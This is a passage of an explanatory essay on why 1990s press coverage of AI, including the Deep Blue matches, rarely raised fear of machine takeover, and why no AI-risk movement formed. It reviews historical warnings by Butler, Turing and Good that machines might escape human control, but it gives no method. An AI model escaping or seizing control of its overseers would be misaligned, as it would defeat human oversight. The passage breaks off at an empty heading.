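# Fear of artificial intelligence in the 1990s press, and why no AI-risk movement formed

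## What was artificial intelligence in the 1990s, and what counts as a movement about its risks?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with making machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding speech, diagnosing a disease or playing chess. In the 1990s, newspapers, magazines and films repeatedly raised the idea that such machines might one day overtake or rule their makers, most prominently in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Yet nobody in that decade set up an organisation to campaign against the danger. Other fears of the period, about human cloning, asteroids and the year 2000 computer bug, did lead to laws, budgets and public programmes.

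How surprising it is that no AI-risk movement formed in the 1990s depends partly on what the machines of the time could do and partly on how much it takes for a fear to become a movement.

### What the machines could do

The AI that companies knew best in 1990 was the expert system, a program that copies a specialist's judgement by applying rules. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, describes how people built one in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down candidate rules and loaded them into a general reasoning program. The engineer then ran test cases, traced each wrong answer back through the chain of rules, and asked the specialist what to change. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' requirements for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into a configuration that the factory could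 build. It started with 480 rules, and the company claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 the company also had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, which undermined the claim that rules would replace expensive experts.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained that expert systems were "brittle", meaning that a small advance in knowledge or a change in practice could make one obsolete. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council history of government support for computing, reports that some companies had this problem. Expert systems were still useful, however, and the book cites an estimate that more than 12,000 were in use late in the decade.

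Programs that took dictation or read handwriting improved considerably over the same years by using statistics rather than rules written by programmers. Dragon Systems, a small American firm, used the probability that any two or three words would follow one another in spoken English. Its 1990 dictation program required users to pause between words. The July 1997 successor, NaturallySpeaking, accepted continuous speech and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. For handwriting, Bell Labs used neural networks, programs that adjust the strengths of many simple connections until the output fits the training examples. From 1996, commercial cheque-reading machines used the Bell Labs method to recognise handwritten digits, as Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*, a later column in Communications of the ACM.

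Mobile robots were small and deliberately not very intelligent. Rodney Brooks, who took over the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1997, took insects as his model because they move well despite having tiny brains. He wanted robots that responded directly to their surroundings. Older robots first computed a model of the room and then a plan. Sony's robot dog, Aibo, went on sale in 1999.

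Chess was different, because a machine could beat the best human player alive. The strongest programs relied mainly on brute-force search, choosing a move by calculating enormous numbers of possible continuations. That skill did not carry over to anything else, though the first generation of AI researchers had expected it to. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, quotes an account of their faith that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought.

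Most of the AI that ordinary people encountered in the 1990s did not look like AI. David Waltz of the NEC Research Institute (Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*) pointed to banking systems that spot attempted card fraud and telephone systems that understand speech. Microsoft's Office 97 had an assistant that watched what users were doing and estimated how likely they were to need help and whether they would mind being interrupted. The title of an MIT thesis on the AI start-ups of the 1980s, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), sums up the field's predicament. The National Research Council wrote that none of the AI systems that had reached the market had shown general human intelligence.

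### The AI winter

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and confidence after promises about AI have failed. One began in the late 1980s and lasted throughout the 1990s. AI researchers had coined the term by analogy with nuclear winter. At a conference panel in 1984, when AI was attracting heavy investment, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years in which the Pentagon's big AI programme collapses, every start-up fails, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects".

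Much of this came true. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced a ten-year, $1 billion programme called Strategic Computing. At the end of 1987 it gave up the flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle. Cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for expensive computers built specially for AI software. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. According to Communications of the ACM, the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, went to work in other fields every year from 1995 to 2010.

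The record of AI's funding is less clear than that of its reputation. The US Commerce Department published a survey of the field, the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, in August 1994 (the date comes from Charles (1995), in *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*). It puts American AI research at just above $200 million a year since 1990, with no collapse. About $150 million of that came from the federal government. The National Research Council gives federal spending in 1988 as $274 million with Strategic Computing and $159 million without it. Federal funding therefore either fell by nearly half or hardly changed, depending on whether one counts Strategic Computing, though the two studies may have defined AI differently. AI companies clearly did suffer. Four publicly held vendors lost a combined $106 million on revenues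 of $473 million from 1988 to 1993, and in 1993 only one of the leading vendors had sales above $40 million.

The AI winter mostly damaged the field's standing, and it also ended the habit of talking about machines as clever as people. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," Brooks wrote. That habit had been fading for a long time. Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something for the coming decades, and that even the boom of the early 1980s was about useful, narrow expert systems. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by Waltz, though he warns that the people who assembled it may have missed a good deal outside their own circles. A researcher who announced in 1995 that machines might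 take over the world would probably have sounded to colleagues like one more person overselling AI.

### An idea older than the field

The idea that machines might escape human control was neither new nor obscure by the 1990s. Samuel Butler, the English novelist, predicted in 1863 that machines would eventually rule the world, and urged people to destroy them all. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a fast machine once it was running, so they had to be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine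 cleverer than any person could design a still better one. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In 1970, Good went further and called for an organisation. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such arguments published on the web forum LessWrong in 2012, quotes him hoping that people would have discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980, and adding that "an association for considering it should be started". His is the earliest such call in the timeline, though he seems to have had a study group in mind more than a pressure group.

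Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had answered such concerns before Good made his appeal. In 1963 he took up the question of machines becoming smarter than people and wrote that, judging by the machines then in existence, the problem was a long way off, if it ever arose. A sceptic could still honestly say the same thirty years later. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history by people who take the risk seriously, calls most of the thinking before 2000 extremely speculative.

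### Which fear?

Takeover fear is the worry that intelligent machines will escape human control and rule, replace or kill people. In the 1990s people had many other worries about computers, and a headline about machines "taking over" could refer to any of them.

A clerk whose employer buys an expert system may lose her job, but the program does what its owner wants, so her quarrel is with the owner. Privacy is similar, since a company or a government compiles the files and the computer makes this cheap. Weapons come closer to the fear of an AI takeover, since the Defense Department was the largest single user of AI in the world, but here too the usual objection was to what people would order the machines to do. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the revival of neural networks, left Carnegie Mellon University for Toronto in the 1980s partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on President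 Reagan's missile defence programme. He was protesting AI researchers' involvement with the military, not the risk of a takeover.

Unreliable software is the problem most easily confused with takeover, because in both cases the machine does something nobody wanted. But a program that orders a fatal dose of radiation because of a coding error has no aims of its own, and the remedy is better testing. In a borderline case, a missile-warning computer might mistake a flock of geese for an attack, and a war might follow. The result would be as bad as anything in the films, but the cause would still be a fault in a fairly simple machine.

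The distinction matters because people did campaign about the other worries. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, for example, spent years on weapons and privacy. Counting such groups as a movement against takeover would dismiss the question of why no such movement formed without answering it.

### What would have counted as a movement

An AI-risk movement would be a set of organisations and supporters acting together, over years, to change how AI is built or governed because they think it could be catastrophic. A frightening book or a mailing list where people argue about the far future does not meet that standard. A movement must have at its core at least one advocacy organisation, meaning a standing body with staff or members, some money, and demands addressed to someone who can grant them.

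Sociologists have long explained why some fears get that far and most do not by strain, meaning that people protest when unemployment or some other upheaval puts them under enough pressure. In 1977 the American sociologists John McCarthy (not the AI pioneer) and Mayer Zald objected that there is nearly always enough discontent to supply a movement. Under their theory, called resource mobilisation, the difference is whether anyone has the money, organisers and networks to act on it. For example, drunk drivers had been killing Americans for as long as there had been cars, and bereaved parents had always been angry. But Mothers Against Drunk Driving dates from 1980, when Candy Lightner, whose daughter had been killed by a drunk driver, began to build an organisation that soon had chapters around the country. Two critics of the theory, Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, argued, also in 1977,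 that poor people had won most by disruption and that building organisations tended to weaken it. Their cases, though, are of people with an injury they could feel every day, such as hunger or unemployment. A danger decades away gives nobody a reason to riot, so organisers probably matter more than usual for fear of an AI takeover.

Resources do not explain why people join one cause and only feel sad about another. To explain this, David Snow and Robert Benford, writing in 1988, looked at framing, the way activists present an issue. They distinguished a diagnosis (what is wrong, and whose fault it is), a remedy, and a motive for the listener to act. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s had all three, in a form short enough to fit on a leaflet. It held that the arms race was making war more likely, that both superpowers should stop testing, building and deploying nuclear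 weapons, and that every voter had a reason to turn out for a local freeze resolution, since a war would spare nobody. A story in which robots simply win offers a diagnosis of sorts, but no remedy and no motive to act.

A movement also depends on political opportunity, the sociologists' term for the openings that a political system gives to outsiders, above all a decision-maker who can be moved by pressure. Doug McAdam's 1982 study of the civil rights movement is the standard example. Black Americans had as much cause to protest in 1930 as in 1955, but by 1955 presidents had reasons to listen. Migration to northern cities had given many Black Americans votes in states that could decide a presidential election, and segregation had become an embarrassment to the US government in the Cold War.

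Together, these theories give a checklist of five conditions. The checklist can mislead, because with five conditions one can always find a missing one and call it the explanation. It is useful only if the alarms that did lead to action met the conditions that fear of an AI takeover did not.

- A danger that people believe in. Enjoying it at the cinema is not enough; they have to think that it could happen to them or to their children.
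- Credible experts who will vouch for the danger in public, preferably from inside the field.
- A remedy that somebody could actually carry out. Butler had a remedy, but smashing every machine in existence was never on offer.
- A target, meaning a person or body with the power to grant the demand. On paper the United States had a good one, since by the Commerce Department's figures the Pentagon paid for roughly three-fifths of the country's AI research.
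- Organisers and money: people willing to give years to the cause, and someone to pay their rent.

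## How common was fear of machine takeover in the press and among the public?

Later content analyses, which count and classify what texts say by fixed rules, suggest that the American press wrote little about AI in the 1990s, that most of its coverage was favourable, and that only a small part of it mentioned fear of a machine takeover. Public opinion is harder to establish, because pollsters asked how computers would affect jobs and privacy but seem not to have asked about takeover.

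### Thirty years of the New York Times

The most detailed count covers only the New York Times. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected every article the newspaper published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than 3 million. They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

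Three workers, hired through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph. They rated on five-point scales how closely it related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked which of fifteen hopes and concerns it contained. One concern was "loss of control" of powerful AI systems, such as Skynet, the military computer in the Terminator films. The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was related to AI and 70% of the time on its mood. Fast and Horvitz averaged the ratings, threw out the irrelevant paragraphs and grouped the rest by article and by year.

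After the AI winter set in, AI coverage fell as a share of everything the Times published. It reached its lowest level in 1995 and did not climb steeply until late 2009. Over the full thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one.

Some writers were pessimistic about AI because they thought it was dangerous, and others because they thought it was making too little progress. The second view was a reason to worry less about a takeover. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988, early in the AI winter.

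The workers found "loss of control" in only 231 of the 8,000 paragraphs, or under 3%, over thirty years. Some of the 231 were probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers had ticked it. To estimate the error, they checked every paragraph that any worker had labelled with another concern, military uses of AI, and agreed with 81% of the labels. Requiring two votes would have made all of those labels correct but missed 41% of the genuine cases, and requiring three would have missed 82%. They kept the looser rule because most of the concerns were already rare.

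If a single vote was as reliable for identifying loss of control as for identifying military uses, about 187 of the 231 mentions were real. It may well have been less reliable, because a killer drone is easier to recognise than a hint that machines might escape human control.

The 187 mentions average about six a year, in a newspaper that published roughly 100,000 articles a year. The 1990s probably had fewer than six a year, because by the end of the period there were far more articles about AI, and the share of them that raised the fear was more than three times its level in the 1980s. The exact number is unclear because Fast and Horvitz show the yearly values only as a line on a chart, and with numbers this small, a few extra articles could move the line noticeably.

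The count could be too low. The search would have missed a columnist's prediction that "computers" or "thinking machines" would one day rule us, unless one of the three search terms appeared in the same paragraph. Reports about Deep Blue could easily have called it just a computer. Fast and Horvitz also had a separate label for a harmful singularity, the supposed point at which machines smarter than humans make the future unpredictable. Their description of it includes humans being replaced or killed, which is also a fear of takeover, but they publish no total for it. Even if the search missed four mentions for every one it caught, the Times would have raised the fear only about thirty times a year, or once every twelve days, and usually in a single paragraph.

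It could also be too high. The workers ticked a concern if it appeared in the paragraph, whether or not the writer shared it, so a review of a film about murderous robots could count. This matters most for the early 1990s. Fast and Horvitz calculated which of the newspaper's subject keywords went with AI more often than their overall frequency would predict, and the link with science fiction was strongest in those years. Other keywords typical of the early 1990s were "handwriting", "translation" and "volcanoes", the last presumably because of Dante II, a walking robot that explored the crater of an Alaskan volcano in 1994. The list for the late 1990s includes "chess", "Mars" and "computer games". "Doomsday" does not appear until 2010–2015.

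Times readers in 1992 who came across the idea of rebellious machines would thus quite often have seen it in connection with a novel or film, as fiction rather than as a claim they were meant to believe.

The Times is only one paper, with an educated readership. Fast and Horvitz use it as a proxy for public opinion, and they tested this by looking for the same fear in five years of posts on Reddit, the online discussion site. The trend there was similar, but the posts date from 2010 to 2015, so they don't show whether the Times reflected public opinion in the 1990s. There is also no earlier wave of press alarm to compare the decade with. For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries of the paper's articles. Just 40 of these mention AI, the earliest from 1977, and another 247 mention robots, which in the 1950s often meant guided missiles.

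### Other papers and other countries

A second American study, *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, adds the Washington Post and covers both newspapers from 1985 to 2020. Software sorted the articles into topics by the words that tend to occur together, and the researchers then identified by hand how the newspapers framed the subject. Coverage was again more optimistic than pessimistic, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because much of the material again comes from the New York Times. Reviewing the research in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) point out that most studies rely on quality newspapers and that the Times dominates several of the largest.

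Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, covered the longest period, 1956 to 2018. They wanted to test a common complaint among AI researchers that journalists turn the public against AI with gloomy stories and pictures of the Terminator. They ran the news texts through a Google sentiment analysis program, which scores how positive or negative a passage's wording is. The results did not support the claim that the coverage was negative.

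This is good evidence against the complaint but rather poor evidence about takeover fear, because sentiment software rates a text's tone, which can be a bad guide to what the text is about. An admiring profile of an inventor who looks forward to his robots replacing mankind would probably score high. A story about a program that finds tumours might score low, since it would be full of words like "cancer" and "death". Fast and Horvitz paid people to read their paragraphs partly because, as they note, ordinary sentiment analysis does not distinguish optimism from pessimism about the future. Ryazanov and colleagues add that such tools are often black boxes, so nobody can trace why a text got its score.

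An overall finding about six decades is also a poor guide to any one of them, because so much of the coverage is recent. In the Austrian press, an extreme example, about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in the final year, according to a study that Ryazanov and colleagues cite. The other 27 years averaged just over 2% each, and those in the 1990s presumably had less.

Averages can hide something else, which Dutch newspapers show. Jessy de Cooker, a researcher at the Fontys university of applied sciences, studied the metaphors that five Dutch dailies had used for AI over fifty years. In the twentieth century, as Innovation Origins (2022) summarises his findings, the papers often wrote about AI in either utopian or dystopian terms, and only later became more realistic. His examples, in English translation, are "incredible mechanics" on one side and "metal losers" on the other.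 If half of a paper's articles promise paradise and the other half ruin, the average tone will come out mild although no single article was. So the American finding that optimism predominated is compatible with some very lurid pieces. (A "metal loser" is an insult to a robot, though, and hardly a warning about one.)

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the British press of the 1990s. The closest study is the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, which searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets from September 1980 to September 2019 for mentions of each country's 150 most cited academic specialists in AI. In Britain, the ten most mentioned specialists accounted for 76.9% of all mentions, and 61.7% of the specialists never appeared.

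That concentration may affect how a fear spreads, because a few quotable people could set the tone for a whole country. But the study did not record whether these people were alarming or reassuring. And because it picked its specialists from Google Scholar profiles in the late 2010s, it would miss a professor whom newspapers often quoted in 1997 but who retired before such profiles existed.

Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, says that nearly 60% of the articles in a study of British AI coverage from 2018 were prompted by a company's products, initiatives or announcements. He also recalls computer scientists complaining to him in private about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots", much the same complaint that Garvey and Maskal tested. Such impressions are probably sincere, but researchers remember alarming articles more easily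 than routine ones about new products. That is also a reason to trust counts over recollections of the 1990s.

Most newer research covers only years after the 1990s. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) goes back to 2006. One recent project, *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026), does include the 1990s. It examines which experts the newspapers quoted and what they claimed, but its preliminary results concern the experts' type, nationality and gender.

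In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that three leading American dailies now tend to write about AI cautiously. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), based on 12,924 articles from 12 sources, reports a "cautionary bias" in North American news. The methods of these studies differ too much from those of Fast and Horvitz for a strict comparison, but the findings suggest that the optimism of the 1990s was not simply the way newspapers always treat new technology.

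### What the pollsters asked

No known poll from the 1980s or 1990s asked the public whether intelligent machines might escape control, rule people or kill them. Such a question may still exist in one of the thousands of old surveys held by the Roper Center at Cornell University. But Fast and Horvitz, who had every reason to look for such polls, wrote in 2017 that polls touching on AI were recent and that nobody had repeated them over time.

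Pollsters did ask about jobs, and worry about them was widespread and fairly steady. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans in eight surveys whether they agreed that "in general, computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate." GovAI, a research group on AI governance, later asked a new sample the same question with "automation and AI" in place of "computers and factory automation" (*Trend across time*). More people disagreed than agreed, and the share who disagreed was about the same as in the older surveys.

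Privacy was the other regular subject. The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported a national survey by the pollster Louis Harris at the start of the 1980s. Sixty percent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life. Slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy, and 80% believed that computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. Since these figures add up to more than 100%, many people must have both valued computers and worried that others would misuse the information in them.

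Poll questions about technology in general have even less to do with machine takeover. HuffPost (2018) searched the Roper archive for old questions to ask again and found that 55% of Americans in 1968 had thought scientific research was changing the world too fast. The technology question it chose from 1998 was whether the internet's benefits outweighed its disadvantages. That was the year after Deep Blue's victory, but the internet was the new technology in people's homes and an obvious thing to ask about.

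Some older surveys came closer to the idea of a machine with power over people. A North American study published in 1970 found that the public saw computers in two ways, as beneficial tools and as awe-inspiring machines that could think. About ten years later, people in Australia told researchers that they were uneasy about the control computers could have over their lives, and that they expected computers to put people out of work and make society less human. "Control" here could mean a computer with a will of its own, but it could equally mean a bank's computer that refuses a loan and a clerk who says he can do nothing about it.

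The Government of Canada (1972) published a survey in which 70% of respondents thought that computers would cause unemployment or could make serious errors because they do not account for human factors. Neither concern involves machines taking power.

In the United States, *Creative Computing*'s *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) briefly mentioned the idea of machine takeover. David Ahl introduced the results by asking whether people saw the computer as "Monster or savior? Slave or dictator?" The statements in the questionnaire were less dramatic. People could agree or disagree, for instance, that a computer is "a tool just like a hammer or lathe", or that computers isolate the people who use them. Among adults, 92% agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers. More than a third of respondents felt that computers dehumanise society to some extent,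 and about a quarter expected them to take more jobs than they create. These answers do not show whether respondents feared that computers would turn against people. *Creative Computing* was also a magazine for computer hobbyists, so its figures are a poor guide to the whole population.

Psychologists of the 1980s and 1990s studied a different fear, which they called computer anxiety. A widely used questionnaire, published by Robert Heinssen, Carol Glass and Luanne Knight in 1987, consists of 19 statements about how people feel when they have to use a computer. One is about hesitating for fear of making a mistake that cannot be corrected, and another is about becoming dependent on computers and losing some of one's power of reasoning. The typical sufferer was a secretary or student who was afraid of wiping out a day's work. The obvious treatment was training and practice, which would not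 reassure someone who thought that machines were going to replace mankind. A programmer with no computer anxiety could hold that belief, so high scores on these tests cannot substitute for the missing poll.

The lack of a poll is little direct evidence of public opinion, because surveys cost money and somebody has to want the answer. An insurance company sponsored the Harris survey on computers and privacy. The National Science Foundation, a government agency, had reason to care whether voters thought automation would eliminate their jobs. Machine takeover had no such sponsor, since it was not before Congress and no industry had anything to lose by it. Millions of people could have been uneasy about intelligent machines without any pollster noticing, or they could just as well have given the matter no thought after seeing a film about it.

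By 2015 pollsters had started asking Americans whether AI could mean the end of human civilisation, and a Monmouth University poll that year found many unsure. Seven in ten had heard of artificial intelligence, but only 12% had heard a lot about recent progress in it. The largest group, 43%, expected intelligent computers to do equal amounts of good and harm. An organiser trying to persuade a senator in 1997 that voters feared such machines would have had no comparable figures, unless the archives hold a forgotten poll.

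## What did the press say when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov?

In May 1997 front pages around the world carried the news that a machine had beaten the best chess player alive. Reporters and columnists wrote mostly about human pride, whether a computer could be said to think, and how much IBM had gained from the match. Very few wrote about machines escaping human control. The American columnist Charles Krauthammer told his readers to be afraid, but he thought machines with a will of their own were perhaps centuries away, and he did not suggest doing anything about them.

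### The two matches

Garry Kasparov, world champion since 1985, first played Deep Blue in a six-game match in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion under tournament conditions. He then worked out the machine's weaknesses, won three of the remaining games, drew two and took the match 4–2.

IBM staged the rematch in Manhattan from 3 to 11 May 1997, with $1.1 million in prize money. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), two computer-chess researchers who watched it, report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts expected Kasparov to win comfortably. He won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue gradually increased the pressure on him until he resigned. Chess players on the internet then discovered that he could have forced a draw, and his assistants told him only after he had drunk a glass of wine at lunch. The next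 three games were draws. In the sixth, he apparently played two opening moves in the wrong order, and he resigned after 19 moves, in under an hour, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½ to 2½.

Kasparov hinted that someone had helped the machine during the second game. IBM denied it, and nobody produced any evidence. At the final news conference, a reporter asked why he had lost heart. "When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm afraid," he replied, according to *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* in the New York Times (Weber, 1997). Columnists gave that remark a lot of attention, but he was explaining why he had played badly against an opponent he could no longer understand, not talking about what machines might do to mankind.

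### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue used brute-force search. It generated its possible moves from the current position, the replies to each, the answers to those replies and so on, and scored the resulting positions. It examined about 200 million positions a second, up from 100 million the year before, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Taking on Deep Blue*. That comes to 36 billion positions in an average three-minute move, Krauthammer wrote in the Weekly Standard's *Be Afraid* (1997), now in the Washington Examiner's archive.

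Even that is nowhere near enough to play out a whole game. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side produces around a billion positions. The program therefore had to stop at some point, perhaps ten or fifteen moves ahead, and estimate which side was better off.

*Mind over Machine*, an MIT thesis on the match (Hoekenga, 2007), explains how Deep Blue estimated the strength of a position. The program weighed up to 8,000 features. Some were simple, such as which pieces each side had left, and others were things a chess teacher might point out. For example, a rook gained some credit for standing on a file (a column of squares), more if the file was open, less if an enemy pawn blocked it, and less still if another piece guarded that pawn. The IBM team set most of these features by hand with advice from grandmasters, and changed the weights when practice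 games went wrong. They also gave the program a book of 4,000 opening positions and a database of endings with five or fewer pieces, though it never needed the database against Kasparov.

Krauthammer wrote that the machine then chose whichever of the 36 billion positions had the highest score. This leaves out the opponent, whose moves also determine which position is reached. Suppose one move leads to a score of +9 if the opponent blunders but −5 if he finds the best reply, while another leads to +1 whatever he does. A program that simply chose the highest score would play the first move and lose to any competent player. Chess programs use a rule called minimax, which scores each move by the opposing reply that is worst for the machine, so they pick the second.

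Many commentators called Deep Blue a calculator because the way it worked did not sound much like thinking. The philosopher John Searle had made the comparison in 1996, in a New York Times report that The Spokesman-Review also ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk" and said that a machine beating people at chess mattered no more than a pocket calculator beating them at adding. After the rematch, the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Computer Column* compared the result to a motorcycle beating a bicycle. A writer for Westword, a Denver weekly, called the machine "a glorified washer-dryer". Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, told reporters that it was not an artificial intelligence project in any way.

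Drew McDermott, the Yale researcher who had warned about an AI winter in 1984, thought this argument would rule out intelligence in any computer or brain. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) argued that if anyone ever builds a truly intelligent computer, each of its computations will look just as blind as Deep Blue's. The same is true of the brain, since no single neuron understands anything. Grandmasters say they do not search millions of positions, but almost everything in a mind happens without its owner noticing. McDermott called Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent because it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

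McDermott and the Indiana University computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter both compared computer chess to flight, but for opposite purposes. Hofstadter said in 1996 that a machine could play chess without deep thought, just as something can fly without flapping its wings. McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue thought about chess was like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap.

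I think McDermott has the stronger case if you accept that brains are physical, but this argument had little bearing on whether AI was dangerous.

People who saw Deep Blue as a calculator had no reason to fear it, because a calculator has no aims. McDermott credited it with a little intelligence, but he saw no threat to humanity in it either.

### 1996: from chess to consciousness

The New York Times carried Kasparov's first defeat by Deep Blue, in February 1996, on page A32. Krauthammer complained about this in a column for Time, where he called the defeat "species-defining". Time's editors added the subheading "Civilization hangs in the balance".

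The column is mostly about chess. Late in the game, while Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue used two moves to capture a stray pawn. A human player would have been too frightened to try this, but Deep Blue had calculated that it could get back in time with exactly one move to spare. Krauthammer predicted that computers would soon calculate so far ahead that people would stop playing them, as they had stopped racing against cars. He then discussed Kasparov's remark that in Deep Blue quantity had become quality. He wrote that something similar had happened in biology, since squid have neurons too, but enough neurons in the right arrangement had produced human thought. He found this scary, but his ten-year-old son did not. The son said "we're just beating ourselves", since people had made the machine.

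A month later Time put the subject on its cover. In *Can Machines Think?* (1996), the journalist Robert Wright began with Kasparov's claim that he was playing to "help defend our dignity", and wondered why human dignity should depend on a game that most people play badly. Wright thought the threat to dignity came from what machines might reveal about people, because if a soulless computer can do more and more of what people do, perhaps people are soulless machines too.

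Wright then spent most of the article on a dispute among philosophers. Daniel Dennett held that smarter computers would help show that the mind is simply the brain at work. David Chalmers thought better machines made consciousness look more mysterious, and his example was Cog, a robot under construction at MIT. Its designers planned to give it an artificial skin so that it would pull its hand away from anything harmful. Electrical signals would fully explain the movement, and the robot would not need to feel pain. Signals could presumably produce the same reaction in people without pain, so it was unclear why people feel it.

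Wright wrote seriously about a serious question, and his article ran on the cover of one of America's biggest news magazines. He even reported that philosophers were considering whether people were creating a new sentient species. But he did not ask what such a species might want, or whether people could stop it from getting what it wanted, so any worry readers took from the article would have been about the soul.

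### 1997: twenty reactions

The rematch was much bigger news. Lienhard, of the University of Houston, lists four articles that the New York Times ran on pages A1 and A14 on 12 May, the day after the last game. Two of the headlines were "Swift and Slashing, Computer Topples Kasparov" and "Not Even a Bleep of Joy". ABC News called Kasparov's defeat a "blue day for humankind".

Newsweek had set the tone before the match with a cover that read "The Brain's Last Stand". Inside, the magazine called Kasparov the hope of humanity and asked readers whose side they were on. Its writer, Steven Levy, said that computers were changing people's lives in ways "beyond our control", but the examples Hoekenga lists are voice-mail systems, Windows error messages and jobs lost to automation. Levy was writing about the pace of change and the everyday annoyance of using computers.

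A week after the match, Saletan (1997) collected twenty reactions for the online magazine Slate and ranked them from the crudest to the most sophisticated. His list is the best guide to the variety of the coverage. The reactions fall into six groups, though a few would fit in more than one.

| What the reaction was about | Number out of 20 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 1 | Computers have taken over muscular work and are now taking over mental work |
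| Calculation or intelligence | 6 | Deep Blue is a fancy calculator; it shows finesse and strategy; chess is a poor test of intelligence |
| Human dignity | 3 | Computers lack emotion, self-awareness, or the sense to walk away from a game |
| Whether Kasparov lost fairly | 4 | He lost his nerve; he abandoned his usual style; IBM cheated |
| Jobs | 1 | A machine need not be creative to put people out of work |
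| The people and the company behind the machine | 5 | Humans built it; IBM was using Kasparov as a pawn |

Even the item about conquest concerns machines that do people's work, and it does not suggest that they might disobey. None of the twenty items comes closer to the question of control than the claim that the computer remains a pawn of its human masters, which denies that there is a problem. Saletan mentions HAL and the Terminator, but apparently only because such articles were expected to include film references.

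The list does not show how common each reaction was. Saletan called conquest "the crudest and most common", so readers must have seen it far more often than one time in twenty. But the coverage they saw seems mainly to have treated the match like a boxing title that mankind had lost and might want back. Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov's great rival, asked for a chance to play the machine and uphold the honour of mankind's chess players.

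The worry about jobs was more practical. A Los Angeles Times editorial asked whether Deep Blue could get a joke or contemplate justice. Saletan replied that nobody gets promoted for contemplating justice, and that AT&T had used computers to help eliminate 85% of its telephone operators, all of whom were more intelligent than the computers. The newspaper's own reporter had been less complacent than its editorial writers. People were consoling themselves with a remark by John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, that chess was merely a form of computation, but the reporter pointed out that von Neumann had said the same of law and economics.

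Other coverage joked about the result. The Virginian-Pilot's editorial *Computer Chess Bolt from Blue* (1997) offered excuses for Kasparov, including that Deep Blue weighed 1.4 tons, so he was still champion pound for pound. It also proposed evening the odds by running the machine on four D batteries.

A few writers came close to expressing a fear that machines would take over. *Computers checkmate human brain*, a column in the student newspaper The Minnesota Daily, asked whether "we are facing mankind's end", and complained that many commentators wanted people to believe they stood on the edge of a precipice. The Economist's *Fool's mate* (1997), published as the match began, said that people's pre-eminence would be in serious danger only when machines could design and build other machines like Deep Blue and, "more to the point, want to". This is close to I. J. Good's 1965 argument, but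 adds that the machines must have a motive. The Economist, however, offered it as a reason not to feel crestfallen if Kasparov lost.

### "Be Afraid"

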